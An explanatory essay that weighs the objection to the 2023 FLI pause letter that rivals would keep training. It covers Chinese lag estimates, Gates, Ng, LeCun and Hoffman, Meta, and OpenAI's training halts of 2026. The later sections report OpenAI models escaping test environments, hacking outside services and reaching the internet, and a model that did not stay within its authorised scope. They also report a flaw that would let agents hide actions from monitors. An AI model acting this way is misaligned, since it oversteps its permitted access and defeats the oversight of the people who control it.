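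These rules delayed products more than training. The final version covered services offered to the public, so it would not have stopped a company from training a model beyond GPT-4 and keeping it private. Critics who worried about the Chinese army or a state laboratory could fairly say that censorship of chatbots offered little reassurance.

The rules may still have held companies back indirectly. Developers have only crude ways to stop a model from discussing a topic, so a company that fears punishment ends up with a less useful product, which earns less money for the next training run. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's language models were not even allowed to count to ten, because that would include an eight and a nine, which together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The effect on training is hard to estimate, but it was probably small over six months.

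### How far behind people thought China was

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published their article in June 2023, about halfway through the months when a pause would have applied. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Their article was about regulation rather than the pause, but they were answering the same objection.

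Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the Senate in May that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, had called the American position "relatively precarious". The article countered that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told the authors that their models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

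They also pointed to how Chinese laboratories worked. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence drew admiring headlines for WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. The same academy later published a long review of the field, and a Google researcher found that large sections were copied from foreign papers.

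People who disagreed tended to point to China's ambitions and resources. The article *The Sino-American tech race* doubted that shortages of data, hardware and expertise would hold China back for much longer. Beijing's local authorities had promised model-builders 15,880 data sets from state-affiliated organisations. Developers could also get around a lack of Chinese text, since GPT-4 did well in Chinese after training on little of it, and Baidu had trained its model on a lot of English. A year after FLI's letter, Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that Americans had been calling for a moratorium while China pursued its plans to become the world's AI superpower. He cited a forecast that China's share of world AI investment would rise from 4.6% in 2022 to 33% by 2027.

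Investment forecasts are weak evidence of what a laboratory can do in six months. But the people who expected the shortages to ease were right that China could move quickly. Taken as a forecast, "two or three years" meant that a Chinese model would match GPT-4 in 2025 or 2026, but DeepSeek released one that did in May 2024.

The estimate may have been a reasonable description of June 2023. However, followers know what works, so they can close a two-year lag in less than two years. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right about the six months that FLI had asked for, but their article was too reassuring about the following two years. American Affairs, a policy journal, later recalled how DeepSeek's release in January 2025 surprised the United States.

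### What Chinese developers took from American research

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese progress relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, which was the claim in their article that mattered most to the pause. They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, and expected them to slow down if innovation slowed elsewhere.

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, and Chinese developers soon copied the design. 01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B, and DeepSeek's first large language model followed Llama closely. Both companies still trained their own parameters, which is the expensive part of building a model. They also made improvements of their own. On Epoch's index, Yi-34B scored almost four points higher than Meta's Llama 2-70B, a model twice its size.

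By 2024 DeepSeek was changing the model design itself. Its V2 model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each word and stores its working memory in compressed form, which makes it cheaper to train and run. V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute, by Epoch's estimates. DeepSeek also continued to borrow. In January 2025 it published a version of Llama 70B, an American model, that it had trained further on the output of its own R1 model.

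This dependence might have helped FLI less than the image of the cyclist suggests. The pause would have allowed Meta to release Llama 2 in July 2023, because Llama 2 was far weaker than GPT-4. Chinese developers would have kept most of the American work they were using. They would have missed out on new work beyond GPT-4, but they would have needed that mainly to overtake OpenAI. Their dependence on American research is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that they would have overtaken a paused OpenAI than to doubt that they would have caught up.

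### DeepSeek and the lag since 2025

Epoch's figures show the gap narrowing and then widening in 2025. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, four points above the preview of OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier, and three points below the full o1, released in December 2024.

American laboratories then moved ahead again. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, about the same as the March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That put DeepSeek about eight months behind, and no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3 from April. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 had come from the United States.

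The estimates from 2026 use different tests and compare different groups of models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Epoch compared open and closed models rather than countries, but nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, and the leading American ones are closed.

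In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes it six months behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skill. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

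AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network on their own, a 32-step job it thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test them on. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed.

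| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average since 2023, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, CAISI's own tests | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

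These figures predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which results to publish, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third, behind those two models. The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the American frontier by a wide margin at hacking, and suggested distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output) as a possible reason.

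### Whether China could have caught a paused leader in 2023

Chinese developers almost certainly could not have caught up within six months. If a pause had begun on 22 March 2023, the first Chinese model known to have matched GPT-4, from DeepSeek, would have arrived thirteen and a half months later. To catch up before the pause ended, a Chinese developer would have had to work more than twice as fast as DeepSeek did.

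The period from March to September 2023 is a fairly good test of what would have happened during a pause. American laboratories released no model clearly better than GPT-4 in those months, so Chinese developers had roughly the same public models to learn from as they would have had under one. They had strong commercial reasons to catch up, but did not. A pause might have led the Chinese government to spend more, or persuaded a few engineers to move, but turning new money into a working cluster of chips takes time.

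This weakens the objection's third premise, that others would reach or pass the frontier, but only if the pause is short. A 14-month pause would have given DeepSeek time to catch up. Rounds and Schmidt were wrong about the six-month pause FLI requested, but they would have had a better case against a long extension.

### Whether the same answer would hold now

FLI could not rely on the same answer today. If OpenAI had stopped after releasing GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, its lead over Z.ai on CAISI's tests would have lasted six months and five days, until Z.ai's model matched GPT-5.2 on 16 June 2026. By Epoch's scores, Z.ai took slightly longer to catch up with GPT-5. OpenAI released that model on 7 August 2025, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 equalled it exactly eight months later.

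If China's developers improved as fast as the frontier has, they would need almost seven months to catch a paused leader, which is longer than the proposed pause. Epoch estimates their lag at only four months, but the average gap underlying that estimate was eight points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The lag in months looks smaller because the frontier advances in jumps. GLM-5.1, for example, came eight months after GPT-5 but less than five months after Google moved the frontier past it.

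A six-month pause by American laboratories would therefore probably end with Chinese developers level with the best public American models or slightly behind them. They could end up further behind because American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil. AISI warned that its hacking results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

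If China's developers drew level, that would still be a serious loss for anyone who values the American lead. The objection that China would carry on was weak against a six-month pause in 2023, but it is much stronger against the same pause now if China does not take part.

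## Gates, Ng and LeCun: the argument that a pause could not bind every laboratory

Critics who never mentioned China could still argue that a large American company, a start-up, or a group of volunteers working from published models would carry on during a pause.

Bill Gates, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Reid Hoffman all criticised the letter in the spring of 2023. Some thought nobody could enforce a pause, while others thought AI research should not slow down even if everyone agreed to it. Only the objection about enforcement is a replaceability claim, because someone who opposes any slowdown would also reject a pause that bound every laboratory.

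### Unenforceable or unwanted

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters on 3 April, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." Citizen Digital carried the interview as *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*. He did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to, "and why to stop". He mostly questioned whether a pause could work, but his last doubt was about whether one was desirable, and he also spoke of AI's "huge benefits". His phrase "one particular group" describes a unilateral pause better than the one FLI had requested.

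Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the letter on 7 April in an online event called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said a pause would "create a lot of harm" by delaying better tools for education and health care. He also said that asking laboratories to slow down did not seem "practical or implementable" while companies and countries were competing.

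A law would address that competition, at least within one country, because it would stop every company at once. Ng thought a law would be even worse than a voluntary pause, and called it "really terrible innovation policy". His main objection was therefore to slowing down. He expected AGI to take decades, so he saw little use in stopping for six months at the start.

Ng also undercut his own claim about enforcement. He reassured the audience that if AI caused harm, governments could pass laws forcing companies to shut down their servers. A government with that power could presumably also forbid a handful of companies from starting large training runs.

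LeCun opposed slowing research as such. He called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. He did not argue that other laboratories would ignore a pause. But he also said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development rather than research, so his principle is a weaker defence of the training runs FLI wanted to stop, although the rules he wanted would have covered what companies release.

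One of LeCun's remarks supports the objection's third premise, that others would reach or pass the frontier. He said OpenAI's lead was "not going to last", because most of the ideas in its products came from work published by Google, Meta's own laboratory and universities. He expected products as good or better "within relatively short order". If he was right, rivals already had most of what they needed and could have caught up with a paused OpenAI. But no American laboratory released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before late September 2023, so catching up would probably have taken longer than six months.

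### Hoffman's syllogism

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the chatbot start-up Inflection AI and was an early investor in OpenAI, set out the objection most fully. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (June 2023), he described a "simple syllogism" that he had put to friends who supported the pause. He argued that if the people who care about AI's effect on society agree to stop, "the other people aren't going to slow down", and development passes to those who care least.

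He repeated the argument that September at CogX, a technology festival in London. City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* reports that he suggested bad actors would ignore a pause and leave the good ones behind.

Hoffman also opposed slowing down in itself. At CogX he agreed that he was an "accelerationist" (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*). On the podcast he said that every month of delay in putting a medical assistant or a tutor on people's phones meant more suffering. He also thought larger models were easier to align, or make behave as people want, so progress itself would bring safety. He would probably have opposed even a pause that everyone observed. But his syllogism is a separate argument, which someone who wants AI to slow down could accept.

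The argument is weakest on who the "other people" are. Hoffman described their attitudes, saying that some disbelieve the risks, some accept them, and some think beating their rivals matters more. But he also said that the developers in the lead had "very deep safety concerns". If no one else could train models beyond GPT-4, a pause would have stopped all such training until careless developers caught up. The argument therefore works only if a careless laboratory was close behind the leaders.

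The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, thought open-source models would always trail the best ones by perhaps six months or a year, and that nobody could stop their developers. Hoffman agreed that there would be more such models and that "to some degree, we have to live with it", but he opposed publishing powerful models because anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

If Greenberg's guess was right and these developers kept up their pace, they would have needed at least six months to catch up with a paused OpenAI. They could have overtaken it during a longer pause, but not during the one FLI proposed.

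Hoffman has since used the same argument against a newer pause letter. In Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, he calls such letters "frankly dumb" because not even 80% or 90% of developers would slow down at the same time. He adds that the competition includes groups in the American technology industry as well as China. But which developers stay out matters more than what percentage join. A pause that 90% of developers joined would fail if Google stayed out, but could work well if the other 10% were all two years behind.

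### FLI's answer: competitive pressure

The Future of Life Institute thought that very few laboratories needed to join. In its FAQ, it also said it believed the leading laboratories "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to keep training larger models. If all of them publicly committed to pausing, none would have to fear pausing alone.

Whether this would have worked depends on what each laboratory wanted most. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two standard cases that fit this situation.

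| A laboratory's preference | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Everyone pauses | The others pause and it continues |
| Second | The others pause and it continues | Everyone pauses |
| Third | Nobody pauses | Nobody pauses |
| Worst | It pauses alone | It pauses alone |

FLI's answer assumes an assurance game, in which each laboratory will stop once it trusts the others to stop, so a public promise may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would make the promise and then break it unless someone was likely to catch and punish it. In both games, a laboratory keeps training when there is no agreement, so the events of 2023 fit either one.

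Some laboratories may have fitted neither case. A company whose leaders think a pause is harmful would carry on even without competitive pressure. LeCun did not decide Meta's policy, but his views suggest that Meta would have been hard to recruit. People who opposed slowing down in principle therefore gave the objection some support, because they included influential researchers in the industry whom a promise from OpenAI would not have persuaded.

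If laboratories would not pause voluntarily, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also doubted that a pause could work without governments. By September 2023 FLI was relying more heavily on governments. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, called the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies "not nearly up to the task". He pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to.

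A moratorium would have answered Hoffman's argument within one country, but it would have come too late. Aguirre hoped Congress would pass legislation in 2024, well after a six-month pause would have ended.

### How anyone would have checked

*Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief from the Future of Life Institute, recommended customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip firmware. These would have made a promise to pause easier to trust, because regulators could have seen who had enough chips for a training run beyond GPT-4 and when such a run had started. The brief also proposed that developers be required to complete a risk assessment before getting access to that much computing power, and that independent auditors test and certify the finished model before deployment.

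For a pause in training, the checks on computing power matter more than the audits. An auditor who examines models before deployment will not see one that a laboratory trains and keeps to itself. The audits would have helped decide when a laboratory could safely resume training and discouraged it from rushing to release any model it had trained in secret.

Almost none of this existed in March 2023. The American government had only a voluntary framework for assessing AI risks, which FLI complained let companies "accept" the risks they created for everyone else. There was no national AI agency for data centres to report to, and American export licences did not show who was assembling large numbers of chips within the country. The pause was meant to provide time to build the tools to enforce it, and FLI argued that it would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers began.

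A pause that started immediately would have needed cruder checks. Laboratories could have declared their large training runs and let outsiders inspect their computing records. Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 would have occupied thousands of chips for months, so many employees and suppliers would have known about it and could have disclosed it. But a company could have disguised the training as several smaller experiments, or as computing for its customers.

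Gates and Ng were thus right that nobody could have enforced a pause in April 2023. A pause could not have held back a laboratory that refused to join, but laboratories that wanted one could plausibly have kept to it, because six months of secret training would have given a cheat a fairly small lead at the risk of a public scandal.

### Meta and Llama 2

Meta, whose chief AI scientist had publicly rejected the pause, released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, nearly four months after the date on the letter. Llama 2 was a family of language models with open weights, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

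Meta's release of Llama 2 would not have broken the pause. The largest Llama 2 model scored about 12 points below GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and Meta had trained it with only a few percent of the computation estimated for GPT-4. The first Llama model known to have used more than that estimate was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta's conduct in 2023 therefore does not show that it would have defied an agreement. The third premise is also weaker for Meta, which was too far behind to overtake a paused OpenAI in six months.

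Llama 2 matters more because Meta gave its weights to others. Meta had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, until someone leaked them in early March 2023. FLI's brief treated that leak as a warning and recommended that governments require watermarks in models so that developers could trace whoever leaked them. Watermarks do not protect against deliberate release, and four months after the leak Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a better model.

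Almost anyone could build on Llama 2. Meta's licence allowed free commercial use, and only companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. The licence prohibited using the model or its output to improve other large language models, but Meta had no practical way to check what people did on their own machines.

A model below the letter's threshold can help a follower in three ways:

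- A start-up can adapt the published model and sell a product without paying for the original training. The income can then help to fund a larger model of its own.
- A developer training from scratch can copy the design and methods, as 01.AI and DeepSeek did, and so avoid experiments that would have failed.
- Engineers who have never worked at a leading laboratory can practise on a large model, which adds to the number of people able to build the next one.

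Llama 2's weights would have been the least useful part for catching up with GPT-4. A developer that continued training Llama 2 until the model had used as much computation as GPT-4 would have saved only a few percent of the total. The design and the experience were more useful, though mainly for matching GPT-4 rather than surpassing it.

FLI also did not say whether someone who continued training a model with open weights had to count the original developer's computation toward the limit on training compute. This would have made little difference with Llama 2, but a second developer could have started from an open model just below the limit and nearly doubled the total computation without exceeding the limit in its own run.

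Ng's reassurance about shutting down servers does not work for downloadable models, because a government can order a company to switch off its own service but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ng did not see this as a problem, and in his discussion with LeCun he called Meta's release of the first LLaMA "a great thing". Hoffman's fear of careless developers applies much more to these models than to the small group of laboratories that FLI wanted to pause.

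### Meta's position in 2026

Meta still opposes a coordinated slowdown, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not argue that others would carry on. On 15 September 2026 he replied on X to Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he said each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it. He gave the example of Meta's Muse model, which the company had delayed "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its competitors to wait.

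He gave commercial reasons: people will not want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for them) that ignore their instructions, and companies are liable for the harm their models cause. *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento da IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, quotes him as saying that any laboratory that does not focus on alignment will fall behind.

Gates said in 2023 that one group pausing would solve nothing. Zuckerberg takes almost the opposite view, that each company should pause by itself when it needs to. If he is right that customers reward safety, a careful laboratory has less to fear from pausing, and the replaceability objection is much weaker, even against a unilateral pause.

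However, customers mainly reward a model for serving them. An agent that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is doing what its user wants, and the hospital has no say in which model the criminal buys. Liability gives companies some reason to prevent such harm, but only if the victim can trace it to the model and the company can pay for it. Neither customer demand nor liability does much to prevent a disaster too large for any company to compensate.

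Zuckerberg also said that Meta would devote most of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable versions of themselves. He invited other laboratories to do the same. This commitment is closer to FLI's request than the Muse delay, because it concerns how a company uses its computing power before it has a product to release. But it does not limit the size of training runs, and a company as large as Meta could use most of its chips to serve people and still train a frontier model with the rest.

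## OpenAI: the leading laboratory's answer and its next models

FLI proposed a ceiling at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a pause would have kept the company from starting on a larger successor. Sam Altman dismissed the letter but said that OpenAI had no GPT-5 in training. If so, OpenAI may have done much of what FLI wanted in 2023 for its own reasons. In 2026, it halted some of its training because its models had escaped from their test environments.

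### The sentence FLI quoted

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that an agreement to limit compute growth might become important "at some point". The Future of Life Institute cited this in its letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The two proposals differ more than this reply suggests. Under a limit on the rate of growth, OpenAI could still have trained a larger model than GPT-4, though perhaps not as large or as soon as it wanted. FLI wanted developers to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Altman had also written about developers agreeing to such a limit, so he broke no promise by continuing without an agreement.

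In the same passage, Altman called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. Under such standards, a developer would presumably stop when it found a problem, whereas FLI's pause would have begun on a set date. Altman held the same view when he responded to the letter.

### Altman's answer

Altman gave one of his first public responses on 13 April, by video link at an MIT event, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that sense, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*.

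The version FLI published does not mention GPT-5, so this complaint applied only to a draft. Altman also said that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after finishing it, but FLI had asked for a pause in training, not a delay in release.

Altman's better point was that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out", as The Decoder (2023) reported. On 23 March, for example, OpenAI had announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web and use other companies' services. A halt to large training runs would not have delayed them. If the next dangers came from connecting existing models to more tools, FLI had asked to pause the wrong activity. But this is at least as good an argument for a wider pause as for no pause, and Altman did not propose a wider one.

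OpenAI does not seem to have published a formal reply. The nearest thing is its 5 April post on AI safety, which does not mention the letter. The company wrote that developers might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It also wanted governments and developers to govern AI worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

In May, Altman and two colleagues suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail, because building superintelligence gets cheaper each year and more developers are trying. This is the replaceability objection, made by the company with the most to lose from a pause. However, they were arguing against a permanent halt, and the objection is much weaker against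 a six-month pause.

Altman was more specific under oath on 16 May, when he told a Senate subcommittee, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post. He added that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. He said audits, outside testing and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, and he wondered what anyone would do when the six months ran out. But he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and have to pause.

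### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

At MIT, Altman had also given a technical reason for not rushing into a larger model. He thought that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November, fitted this description. Developers paid a third of GPT-4's price for input text and half its price for output. The new model could take in about 300 pages at once, and its knowledge ran to April 2023, compared with September 2021 for the original GPT-4.

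A week later Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but gave no release date. "Working on" a model can mean planning, collecting data or running small experiments. OpenAI first announced a training run in May 2024, when it said it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it did not name.

| Date | What OpenAI said or released |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | Not training GPT-5, and would not "for some time" |
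| 16 May 2023 | No plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months |
| 7 June 2023 | Still not close to starting |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 13 November 2023 | Working on GPT-5 |
| 28 May 2024 | Had recently begun training its next frontier model |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 arrived almost 29 months after GPT-4, but OpenAI had surpassed GPT-4 long before then. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored more than 16 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. OpenAI was also still building very large models, and called GPT-4.5 its largest yet. Epoch later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the model names don't reliably show the size of the training runs.

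### Whether OpenAI paused without agreeing to

If Altman's testimony was accurate, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 between 22 March and 22 September 2023, the six months of the proposed pause. But FLI's limit covered every model more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI could have trained one under another name without making Altman's statement false.

OpenAI did some substantial training for GPT-4 Turbo. At least part of it must have come after FLI's letter, because the model's training data covered events up to April 2023. If OpenAI started from GPT-4's parameters, Turbo's total training compute was greater than GPT-4's, even if only slightly, which would have broken the pause on a strict reading. The breach would have been minor, though, because FLI was worried about the next big jump in capability.

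A larger run is harder to rule out. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that in mid-2023 OpenAI had started a training run, code-named Arrakis, partly to test a design for its next large model. The run went slowly and the results disappointed the company. The amount of compute Arrakis used is not public, so we don't know whether it crossed the threshold. But a test run of a new design during those months suggests that OpenAI had not stopped large-scale training.

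Some evidence besides Altman's word supports his denial that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He would have risked prosecution by lying under oath, and OpenAI released no clearly larger model until 2025. The Decoder noted that his statement at MIT conflicted with a Morgan Stanley analysis from February 2023, which described GPT-5 as already in training. The bank was probably wrong, because a successful run under way that February should have produced a model well before August 2025.

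OpenAI therefore probably postponed its largest training run for the six months FLI had in mind. This differed from the pause in the letter because nobody outside the company could check it and no other laboratory had agreed to match it. FLI also did not cause it, since Altman described what OpenAI was already planning.

OpenAI's refusal is harder to explain by competition because the company did not intend to start a new run anyway. Promising not to start one would have restricted it little, beyond removing its freedom to change its mind, and might have reassured rivals, as FLI hoped. But a formal pause would also have done little to slow OpenAI, because its next big run was still some way off.

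Nobody overtook OpenAI during those months, and Google did not release Gemini until December 2023. This is some evidence against the third premise, that others would reach or pass the frontier. But OpenAI had a head start, because it had finished GPT-4 long before anyone else could study it. A laboratory that paused on the day it finished a model, with rivals close behind, could not count on the same result.

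### The halts of 2026

Three years after the letter, OpenAI stopped some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models, and four other services. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its models during training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions.

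On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models the company planned to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it does well. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

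A second problem overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra, its unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and confined it to more secure computing environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, as GPT-6 Astra.

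OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after restricting Astra, the company cut the number of chips running RL on Astra-class models by 59.2% and increased the number running RL on other models by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

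OpenAI wrote that compute "remains valuable and flexible", so researchers will find other uses for it whenever new controls block one. Here, staff within a single company moved their chips to other models. Under FLI's pause, a laboratory could likewise have used its spare chips for small experiments or to serve customers. The restriction was still useful, because OpenAI was running less of the model it was most worried about.

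The widest halt came in September. On the 20th, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, where it contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, 11 days after it began, resuming reinforcement learning training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

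OpenAI also withheld a finished product. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

| OpenAI's halt in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | RL on the latest models planned for release | Some other research, under stronger controls | Two weeks |
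| Largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| Astra, from 7 August | Astra work outside high-security environments | RL on other models | Until OpenAI moved each job |
| September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Releases of other models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its public release | GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model | Replaced on 17 November |

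Sankar asked the Senate in 2023 what would be different after a pause. OpenAI could give a fairly specific answer about its September pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company set teams of its own agents to break out of the training environment, and that they found flaws in almost every service still connected to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models with no internet access.

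Outsiders have not confirmed all of this work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

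### What rivals released and where OpenAI stood

OpenAI's customers would hardly have noticed the September pause. The company introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its list of releases. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price.

Among OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially for a limited group of users. On 7 September GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 53 points, but by 29 September Opus 5.5 led with 58.

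OpenAI lost its share of the lead while some of its training was paused, but the pause cannot have been the reason, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only two days into it and must have trained the model earlier. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra more plausibly set the company back that autumn, because that model would have reached customers in October.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after dropping its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Customers therefore got a new flagship between two and a half and seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November.

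OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was slightly uneven because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113 (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). A company's own figures on one benchmark do not prove that it leads overall, but OpenAI was clearly still competing at the frontier two months after it stopped.

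### Eleven days and six months

The 2026 halts were too short to show that a leading laboratory can pause without falling behind. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that pace, a laboratory that made no progress would fall behind by about 0.4 points in 11 days and about 0.5 in two weeks, differences too small for the index to detect. In six months it would fall about seven points behind.

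Rivals also had little chance to respond. OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause only after it had ended, and the September pause several days after it began. Competitors that knew a six-month halt was coming could recruit the paused laboratory's researchers, court its customers and rent the computing power it was not using. Investors might also move their money. Neither group would do much of this in 11 days, especially if they did not know about the pause.

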